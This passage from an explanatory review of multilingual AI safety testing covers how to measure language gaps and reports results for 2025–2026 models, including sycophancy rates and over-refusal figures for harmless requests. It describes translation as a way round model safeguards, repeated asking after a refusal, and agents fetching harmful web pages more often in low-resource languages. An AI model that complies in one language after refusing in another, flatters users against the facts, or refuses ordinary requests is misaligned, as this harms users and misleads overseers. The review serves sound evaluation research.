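The unsafe rate is 7% in English (14 of 200) and 14% in Bengali (28 of 200). Only the 22 prompts with different outcomes in the two languages contribute to the seven-point gap, since the other 178 affect both rates equally. The gap's margin of error is 4.5 points if the calculation pairs the two answers to each prompt, and 6.0 points if it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

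Nawal and colleagues used such paired counts to compare labels before and after translation. Of 163 Igbo answers, 31 changed from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe, so the harmful share rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. They also corrected for making several comparisons. Without this correction, a tester who compares 78 languages with English at the usual 5% threshold should expect about four apparent differences even if none exist.

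### Repeated runs

Chat models' answers are usually partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. A tester who collects only one answer per prompt can't tell a prompt that always gets a harmful answer from one that gets a harmful answer one time in five.

Zhang and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to every prompt in every language. They chose that number using a simulation in which a single trait, general safety, determined how likely each model was to answer safely. The main pattern in the simulated results accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

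More runs don't make up for too few prompts. Suppose that 20 out of 100 prompts each have a 50% chance of an unsafe answer and the other 80 have none, so that the true rate is 10% (invented numbers again). The margin of error depends on how the tester adds more answers:

| Design | Answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 run | 100 | 5.9 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs | 1,000 | 4.2 |
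| 1,000 prompts, 1 run | 1,000 | 1.9 |

Repeating the same 100 prompts more times can't bring the margin of error below 3.9 points, because a different 100 prompts might include more or fewer risky ones. Treating the ten runs as 1,000 independent answers would give a margin of 1.9 points, less than half the correct figure. Zhang and colleagues' 1.9 million answers shouldn't be treated as independent either, because they come from 315 prompts, ten languages and 16 models, most of which were tested at several randomness settings.

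A tester who runs each prompt several times also has to decide what counts as a failure. The tester can report the average share of answers that are unsafe, or the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer. If every answer has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the first measure is 5% however many runs there are, but the second reaches about 40% after ten runs. The first is better for estimating the risk to ordinary speakers, who ask once, and the second for estimating the risk from determined misusers, who can ask again.

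*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that mixed the two measures. The comparison reported a success rate of 89% for one method of attacking a model and 31% for another. The first method succeeded if at least one of 392 answers to a prompt was harmful, while the second had only one answer per prompt. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer each time will produce at least one about 98% of the time.

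When Chouldechova and colleagues tested two LLaMA-2 models, about 20% of single answers were harmful at all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as they increased the randomness. A test that ran each prompt ten times in Bengali and once in English, and counted any unsafe answer as a failure, would show a language gap even if each answer were equally likely to be unsafe in both languages.

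### Counting only prompts answered safely in English

To measure how often translation defeats a safeguard that works in English, some researchers keep only the prompts that a model answered safely in English and calculate what share of those it answers unsafely in another language. In the invented table above, the model answered 186 prompts safely in English and 18 of those unsafely in Bengali, so the conditioned rate is 18 ÷ 186, or 9.7%.

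*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) applied this measure to ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The models' average conditioned rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026), which has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. The company's 2025 article seems to describe the same test. The prompts came from several existing sets, including MultiJail. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples. An automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, or roughly 270 for each model in each language. The article reports high agreement between the grader and human experts but gives no figure.

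A conditioned rate counts prompts that get a safe answer in English but an unsafe one in another language. It ignores prompts that go the other way, so it can never be negative and does not measure the gap between languages. If a model gave unsafe answers at random to 10% of prompts in every language, its conditioned rate in Bengali would be 10%, even though language made no difference. Testers can measure this effect by asking the English prompts twice. If 4% of the prompts that got safe answers the first time get unsafe answers the second time, about four points of the conditioned rate can be explained without any difference between languages.

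The condition also gives each model a different test. A model with weak safeguards in English fails the hard prompts there, which removes them from its calculation, while a model with strong safeguards keeps them. In this invented example, each model faces 50 easy and 50 hard prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 50 easy, 50 hard | 50 easy, 10 hard |
| Of these, unsafe in Bengali | 5 easy, 25 hard | 8 easy, 6 hard |
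| Conditioned rate | 30 of 100 (30%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |

Model B looks safer. But suppose model A was unsafe in Bengali on 5 of those 10 hard prompts, and the tester compares the models only on the 60 prompts that both answered safely in English. Model A's rate is then 10 out of 60 (17%), and B's is still 23%, so A looks safer.

Migone used the same answers to calculate the conditioned rate in three ways, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. The range of 21.9% to 44.4% is therefore better evidence that safeguards often fail after translation than it is of which model is safest.

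Migone's results for language families are also mixed. Unsafe answers were concentrated in some families, and these were broadly the same families for each model. Bad translations could explain that overlap, because every model received the same translations. But the pattern across families also differed between models, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

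Zhang and colleagues' version of item response theory takes a different approach. Instead of removing prompts, it estimates how much each part of the test contributes to an unsafe answer. The probability that a model answers a prompt safely in a given language is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The symbols have these meanings:

- **θ (theta)** is the model's general level of safety.
- **δ (delta)** is the adjustment for that model in that language. A negative value means that the model is less safe there than its general level suggests.
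- **β (beta)** is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- **γ (gamma)** is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- **τ (tau)** is the additional difficulty of that prompt in that language. This is the language gap from the MultiJail audit.
- **α (alpha)** is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- **σ (sigma)** is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when *x* is zero.

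For English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero. In an invented example, a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 2. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(2 × 1.5) = σ(3), or 95%. The next table adds invented values for Bengali one at a time.

| Added for Bengali | Value inside σ | Probability of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (English) | 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3.0 | 95% |
| γ = 0.3 | 2 × (2 − 0.8) = 2.4 | 92% |
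| δ = −0.2 | 2 × (1.8 − 0.8) = 2.0 | 88% |
| τ = 0.6 | 2 × (1.8 − 1.4) = 0.8 | 69% |

Most of the fall comes from τ, so this prompt has a problem in Bengali that most other prompts don't. The tester should check the translation first, then whether the request means something different to Bengali speakers.

For a much safer model with θ = 4, the same values lower the probability of a safe answer only from 99.9% to 99.2%. That drop is less than one percentage point, but it makes an unsafe answer about nine times as likely. The formula describes both models with the same language and prompt effects, which neither a ratio nor a difference can do.

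The answers alone cannot fully separate these effects. If every prompt is harder in Bengali by the same amount, the formula fits equally well with a higher γ or with a higher τ for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose behaviour varied least between English and the other languages, and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most of the other τ values would be near zero, with a few large exceptions. As a result, if a poor translator had made all the Bengali prompts slightly harder, most of the effect would appear in γ and look like an effect of Bengali itself.

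The choice of English as the reference also affects which gaps rank as the largest. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the reference, pairs of the resulting lists of the 100 largest language gaps shared about 55 entries on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but a prompt's appearance on one list is weak evidence by itself.

They also tested how well the formula predicts the safety of answers that were not used to fit it. They measured the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one; guessing would score 0.5. The formula scored 0.94 when they held back random answers and 0.88 when they held back an entire language. When they held back an entire family of models, which is similar to predicting for a new developer's model, it scored 0.83. That was slightly worse than the 0.86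 they got by simply looking up how often other models had been safe on the same prompt in the same language.

Zhang and colleagues left out invalid answers, assuming they were missing at random. Only 0.7% of their answers were invalid or missing, so the assumption hardly affects their results. It would matter a great deal for a model like the chat version of LLaMA-2, which often failed to answer in Bengali.

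The method also needs results from many models, because it estimates how hard a prompt is from how different models handle it. A developer testing only one model can use the paired table instead.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison must meet two conditions before its statistics are worth calculating. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing. They give the example of a drug trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate measures what the tester says it measures.

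To check the first condition, they recommend writing down in advance what counts as a harmful answer, what range of requests the prompts represent, and under what circumstances someone sends them. Comparisons between languages fail this check when something besides the language changes. Gaikwad cites a test called MM-ART that reported up to 195% more safety failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English prompts. Both the language and the length of the conversation changed, so we can't tell from the figure how much each contributed.

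Comparisons over time are just as easy to get wrong. Gaikwad contrasts the pooled rate of 9.3% with the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported for GPT-4 in 2023, and considers the drop consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two figures come from different tests of different companies' models, so they don't show whether any one company's models became safer, became less safe or stayed the same. For the same reason, Migone's rates of 21.9% to 44.4% don't show that the ten models he tested are less safe than the small Llama model Gaikwad tested.

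The second condition fails if the prompts aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about politics from a published test. They judged that helping with one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly allowed. A high rate of "unsafe" answers to such prompts is weak evidence about safety in any language. The condition also fails if the judge makes different errors on the two sets of answers. In one of their examples, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two equally unsafe systems, but its verdicts give unsafe rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

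Readers often can't check either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They add that a rate often can't be recalculated later unless the researchers kept very detailed records. A multilingual test should therefore have a file with one row for every answer, including invalid ones, that records the prompt, language, model, settings, run number and label. With this file, anyone can recalculate the rate with another denominator, pair the languages prompt by prompt or change the condition on English.

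## Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Some model families still give more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, as chat models did in 2023, but others now give their highest share of unsafe answers in English. Independent researchers have mostly tested small or inexpensive models, so these results may not apply to each developer's strongest model.

### Sixteen models on the MultiJail prompts

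Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of the newer tests, sending the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages to 16 models: six from Google (Gemini), four from xAI (Grok), three from OpenAI (GPT), two from Anthropic (Claude) and one from DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a few dated from 2024.

They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 combinations of model and setting, or "configurations". Each configuration produced ten answers to each of 315 prompts in each of ten languages, for a total of just over 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was invalid, and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. A refusal that included some usable detail scored 3, so it counted as unsafe.

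| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe rate over all languages (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |

The GPT models came closest to the 2023 pattern. Their highest unsafe rate was often in Swahili or Javanese, whereas the worst language for both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 was Bengali. Their overall rates were similar to GPT-4's 2023 average of 5.5% over the same prompts and languages. Deng and colleagues, however, used a different judge.

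English was not the least safe language for any Gemini configuration either, but the rate of unsafe answers varied widely across the six. Newer models were not always safer on these prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest Gemini model, had the highest rate in its family and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest. Among the Claude models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and the older Claude 3 Haiku the lowest.

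Grok reversed the pattern, with an unsafe rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The gap came mainly from the versions that answer immediately, which had rates of about 35% in English and 19% in Bengali. The versions that write out their reasoning first had rates of about 10% and 7%.

DeepSeek's model was also least safe in English at every setting. However, its overall rate was about 3%, so the differences between languages were probably small.

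The reversal is less widespread than the count of 22 configurations out of 61 suggests, because configurations of the same model behave almost alike. When Zhang and colleagues used one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. If language made no difference, one or two would be least safe in English by chance. Four of the six are Grok models, so the evidence comes from one family with a large reversal and two other models with weaker ones.

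English also had the highest unsafe rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations. Grok accounted for about a quarter of those configurations and had by far the highest rates, so the pooled ranking largely reflects Grok.

More prompts drew a mixture of safe and unsafe answers over the ten attempts in the low-resource languages Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. Asking again after a refusal might therefore get an unsafe answer for more prompts in these languages, even if their average unsafe rate is no higher.

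A model that was safe on one type of harm was generally safe on the others. In the MultiJail results, the main factor behind the differences in safety was 7.4 times as large as the next one, so a single overall rate describes a model fairly well. Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest language gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. For theft, the result depends heavily on one prompt about starting a car, which the translation audit had already flagged. That prompt accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without those eight, the average gap for theft falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, below the average for hate speech.

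### Objections to the English result

A model might look safer in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, the only family that showed signs of the problem, by having GPT-4.1-mini look for answers that revealed a failure to understand the language. The overall figure of 2.2% covers the three low-resource languages, which differed considerably:

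| Grok's answers | Unsafe (%) | Did not understand the language (%) | Unsafe after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

The corrected rates leave out the answers that showed incomprehension. Even if all of those answers had been unsafe, Grok's rate in Javanese would still be below 20%. The check counted any engagement with the content as understanding, so it would miss a model that misread the request and gave a plausible answer to a different question. But Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of answers from the models least safe in English. The typical pair was a detailed, compliant answer in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

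GPT-5.2 may also have judged English answers more strictly, or OpenAI's own models more leniently. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 9,450 answers from three models. With Claude as the judge, the unsafe rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini, from 28.8% to 32.7% for a Grok model and from 2.8% to 3.6% for DeepSeek's model. Gemini's labels changed the rates by at most 1.3 points. The size of a rate therefore depends on the judge, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order.

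The judges disagreed about 9.5% of the English answers, 11.6% of the Bengali and 16.0% of the Javanese. The Grok versions that answer at once had a gap of about 17 points between English and Bengali. Judging errors on that scale could produce this gap without a real difference only if they mostly made answers look safer in one language and less safe in the other. That is unlikely, but a bias of a few points could easily determine which language ranks last for a model as safe as DeepSeek's.

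A stronger objection is that the MultiJail prompts were written in English to provoke English-speaking models, and translation may have weakened them. Zhang and colleagues reply that unfamiliar translated wording should make models less safe outside English, but they found the opposite. Their reply doesn't address the possibility that translation made the requests milder, as it may have in Lee and colleagues' Korean test.

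Their better argument is that every model family received the same translations, yet the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese while Grok was least safe in English. Weaker translations could lower every model's rate of unsafe answers outside English, and so make English look less safe than other languages for a few models whose rates were close. But they could hardly explain why Grok's rate was almost ten points higher in English than in Bengali when other families showed no such gap.

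### The same models on XSafety

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with about 300 XSafety prompts in each of ten languages. Most of XSafety's prompts were originally Chinese, so this helps test the objection about English prompts. They collected one answer per prompt and dropped eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors, leaving 53 configurations in total.

Again, 22 configurations were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok configurations. A reversal can therefore occur even when the prompts were not originally written in English, but a model that shows it on one test may not show it on another.

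XSafety has no Swahili or Javanese prompts, which explains part of the change in the GPT models, since they had often done worst in those languages. The change is still striking, because in 2023 ChatGPT was far safer in English than in any other XSafety language. However, with one answer to each of about 300 prompts, a rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could easily change which of ten languages comes last.

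### LinguaSafe and its twelve languages

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with about 45,000 prompts in 12 languages. The prompts include translations, cultural adaptations and text originally written in each language. This makes the test more realistic but means that the prompts differ between languages.

Their "vulnerability score" combines a model's failures to pick out unsafe prompts in multiple-choice questions with its unsafe answers. Lower is better, but a score of 20 does not mean that 20% of answers were unsafe. The table shows five of the models. The columns for other high-resource and medium-resource languages are averages of four and five languages, respectively.

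| Vulnerability score | English | Other high | Medium | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 19.8 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 13.0 | 13.8 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 31.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 47.0 | 33.0 |

Eight of the nine models scored better in English than their average across the other languages, although English was the best language for only four. The link between a language's score and its amount of data was much weaker. Bengali was the worst language for three models and Malay for none. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had their worst scores in Hungarian, a medium-resource language.

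Some of the best scores probably reflect caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.0 in Arabic and 5.9 in Thai, about half its English score, but Ning and colleagues found that it also often treated harmless prompts in those languages as dangerous.

DeepSeek's model was safest in English on this test and least safe in English on MultiJail. The two research groups may have used different versions of the model, and they measured different things. A claim about a model family's safest language is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

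### Agreement with the user in 38 languages

A model can also do harm through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes regardless of the facts. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for it on 33 topics, ranging from entertainment to illegal activities. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and four of them were from 2024.

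For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, rather than having the model generate a reply. They then calculated which of the two the model assigned a higher probability per token. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply had the higher probability.

They divided the 38 languages into three groups. Nineteen are high-resource, 14 are low-resource, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

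| Sycophancy rate (%) | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

These results are the clearest recent support for a link between unsafe answers and a shortage of training data. The rate rises from left to right for five of the six models, though only slightly at first for Gemma 3. The sixth, Sarvam-M, has specialised training in Indian languages and did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, as in the high-resource one. Its rate nearly tripled in the languages that are almost absent from training.

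The models' gap between high-resource and almost absent languages was no smaller on safety-critical topics than on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, it was 19.8 points on safety-critical topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

Shah and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing preference for agreement, but the models may instead have lost the ability to tell the replies apart. Most of the rates in the right-hand column are fairly close to 50%, and a model that understood nothing would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, provided neither reply was easier to predict for some other reason. This explanation works less well for safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, where several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time. The test does not measure how often these models would write a harmful reply themselves.

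### Agents that open web pages

Chat tests also don't measure the behavior of agents, which are models that can use tools, for example to fetch a web page. Nawal and colleagues gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help carry it out.

On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in the other six languages. Every model had a higher average in those six languages than in English. The next table groups the models by size and by whether the public can download them. Its columns for lower-resource languages cover Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

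| Models | Opened: English (%) | Opened: Chinese and Hindi (%) | Opened: lower-resource (%) | Then harmful: English (%) | Then harmful: Chinese and Hindi (%) | Then harmful: lower-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Two larger open models | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Four closed models | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

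Whether a model opened a page mostly followed the 2023 pattern, except in the two larger open models. The harmfulness of the answers did not follow that pattern. After opening a page, the closed models gave harmful answers more often in Chinese and Hindi than in the lower-resource languages.

The small open models became less harmful after opening a page in a lower-resource language, but they often failed to identify what the user wanted. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise the requests, the models identified the goal 99.2% of the time in English and between 10.0% and 48.4% of the time in the four lower-resource languages.

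Opening a page is not harmful in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also asked for harmless summaries to check whether the models might just use their tools more freely in other languages. The closed models opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the share rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so the models were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo.

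Across both steps, the closed models gave a harmful answer to 17.7% of requests in English and to 28.2% to 55.3% in the other languages, depending on the language. The first step also weakened when the user supplied no address and the model had to decide whether to look something up. In that case, the closed models used the tool for 14.9% of harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

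In a separate experiment with English requests and pages in other languages, Nawal and colleagues told the closed models to answer either in English or in the page's language. Answering in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nearly all of the increase came from Chinese and Hindi, where the share rose by 12.3 points. The change in Igbo and Swahili was too small to distinguish from chance.

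OpenAI models translated the requests, and no native speakers checked the translations. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest automatic check, the increase in opened pages fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points, so poor translation explains little of the increase.

A model that does well in a chat test may still be unsafe as an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to at most 4.4% of the MultiJail prompts, averaged over the ten languages. As an agent, it opened the page for 21.3% of the English requests and 77.4% of the Igbo ones. When it opened the page, it gave a harmful answer 44.4% of the time in English and 79.9% in Igbo. Overall, it gave harmful answers to roughly 9% of the English requests and 62% of the Igbo ones.

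### Rates that developers publish

Developers test their own models before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, reports how often the model gave a harmless answer to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The test covers 16 subject areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

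Anthropic ran it in two ways. One used the API, through which other companies' software reaches the model, with no system prompt (instructions given before the conversation). The other used the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service.

| Model | Harmless answers, API (%) | Harmless answers, claude.ai (%) | Over-refusal, API (%) | Over-refusal, claude.ai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
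| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 99.53 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 98.54 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67 | 99.20 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94 | 99.54 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.33% of the requests without a system prompt and 0.47% with the claude.ai system prompt. A company that builds a service on the API has to write its own system prompt, so the lower rate may not apply to its users. Neither rate reflects the additional filters that Anthropic applies in live use.

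Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of these models on the API. Anthropic attributes most of this model's shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, while the model judge in the joint test by government institutes often accepted similar ones, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

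None of the seven languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. English, French, Mandarin and Russian are high-resource, and Arabic, Hindi and Korean are medium-resource. Shah and colleagues do place Hindi in their low-resource group, but Nawal and colleagues count it among the higher-resource languages. The card's harmless rate therefore provides no evidence about Swahili, Javanese or Igbo, in which other researchers found weaknesses in some models.

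Merging the languages also hides any differences among the seven. If each language had the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1 could have an unsafe rate of 3.3% in six languages and 17.5% in the seventh, and the merged harmless rate would still be 94.67%. The same assumption allows a smaller gap on claude.ai, where one language could have an unsafe rate of 3.3% if the other six had none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, does compare the same seven languages. It reports similar results for harmful requests in all of them, though the model was least safe in English. Over-refusal was higher in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other four. The model may therefore have been slightly safer outside English partly because it was more cautious in general, as several models were in the Korean test by Lee and colleagues.

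Recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores on this standard test, so Anthropic also wrote a harder one with 140,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Opus 4.6 gave harmless answers to 99.18% of the harmful prompts in the harder test, but Anthropic ran it only in English.

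## Finding out why a model is less safe in a language

When a model refuses a request in English but helps with it in Hausa, the two answers don't show why. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and named four explanations: uneven pretraining, too little preference data from native speakers, safety patterns that transfer poorly inside the model, and tests that ignore culture. Such tests can hide or exaggerate a gap, but they can't make a model unsafe. The other three explanations are hard to separate because a language with little pretraining text usually also has few safety examples.

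The table sets out the main candidate causes and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the request | Have it summarise harmful requests and answer harmless ones in the language | Wrong summaries and useless answers |
| Safety training had no examples in the language | Train copies of the model with and without such examples | Only the copy with the examples becomes safer in the language |
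| The model recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | Compare its internal activity on harmful prompts and on similar harmless ones | The activity differs clearly, but the model answers both |
| The request involves a concept foreign to the culture | Compare a literal translation with a culturally adapted version | The model refuses one version much more often than the other |

A model can be less safe in a language for several reasons at once. Outsiders can test any model with summaries, harmless requests and adapted prompts, but they can retrain it or examine its internal activity only if the developer has released its weights.

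### Harmless requests as a first check

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages to small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused 9.8% of the harmless requests in the low-resource group. The averages conceal very different behaviour:

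| Refused, harmful / harmless (%) | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 86.2 / 1.0 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 66.6 / 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 38.6 / 0.8 | 9.8 / 7.0 | 20.8 / 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 22.9 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 5.4 | 43.5 / 39.8 |

Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in Swahili, but it refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones, so most of those refusals can't come from recognising harm. In Amharic it refused almost nothing. Llama 3.1 refused over a third of the harmful requests in Swahili and hardly any of the harmless ones, so it could tell at least some of them apart. These counts don't show why it answered the rest of the harmful requests.

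### What safety training changed

The best-known attempt to find the cause by training models is *The Language Barrier*, by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues. They sorted answers to harmful prompts into harmful, harmless (refusals) and irrelevant, and calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all answers)

The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, unlike the unsafe rate that Deng and colleagues used. A safe and competent model has a low harmful rate and a high following rate.

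GPT-4 gave both harmful and irrelevant answers more often in nine low-resource languages than in nine high-resource ones. In the high-resource languages, its following rate (the share of answers that were relevant) was at least 98%, and its harmful rate (the share of relevant answers that were harmful) was 0% to 2%. In the low-resource languages, its following rate ranged from 65% in Kamba, a Kenyan language, to 82% in Armenian, and its harmful rate from 25% in Khalkha Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. Because 72% of the Igbo answers were relevant, about 27% of all answers in Igbo were harmful.

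To find out where the problem arose, Shen and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 before any safety training. They machine-translated a public preference dataset and trained two copies of the model on all the languages together. One copy learned to imitate the good replies (supervised fine-tuning). The other went on to reinforcement learning, in which a reward model trained on the translated preferences scored its replies. They compared both copies with Meta's own chat version in five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

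| LLaMA-2 (7B) | Harmful rate, high (%) | Harmful rate, low (%) | Following rate, high (%) | Following rate, low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before safety training, the rates of harmful answers in high-resource and low-resource languages differed by three points. Fine-tuning lowered the rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones, which widened the gap to 13.2 points. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had rates 11.4 points below the starting model's in the high-resource languages and 2.4 points below in the low-resource ones. The paper reports larger reductions for the high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracts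 the final rates from the low-resource starting rate. Fine-tuning on examples in a single low-resource language brought no benefit in either group.

The gap therefore appeared during safety training, even though the training data were balanced across languages. Shen and colleagues conclude that the cause probably lies in pretraining, when the model saw too little Hausa or Igbo to learn much from later safety examples in those languages. The reward model's accuracy supports this explanation. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance, so reinforcement learning in low-resource languages rewarded answers more or less at random.

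The conclusion is open to doubt. Software translated the training examples, and garbled examples in Kamba would teach a model little even if it knew Kamba well. The harmful rates in low-resource languages also cover only a minority of the answers, because most answers were irrelevant. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant answers gives a rough share of all answers that were harmful. In low-resource languages, this is about 20% before safety training and 21% for Meta's chat version. By that measure, Meta's training made no difference in those languages, because the model refused more often but also stayed on the subject more often. The chat version's harmful rate of 35.6% in high-resource languages is also far above the 2.22% that Deng and colleagues found for a chat version of LLaMA-2 on MultiJail, so the prompts or the judges must have differed a great deal.

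The only direct test of pretraining gave a weak result. Shen and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than LLaMA-2's in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

The pretraining explanation still fits small models and the languages with the least text. The small open models in Nawal and colleagues' test often failed to identify what the user wanted. The explanation fits larger commercial models less well. Zhang and colleagues found signs of not understanding in only 0.32% of GPT-4.1-mini's Javanese answers, yet the GPT models were often least safe in Javanese or Swahili. A model evidently needs enough pretraining in a language for safety training to work there, but even then it may not refuse harmful requests.

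### What a refusal direction is

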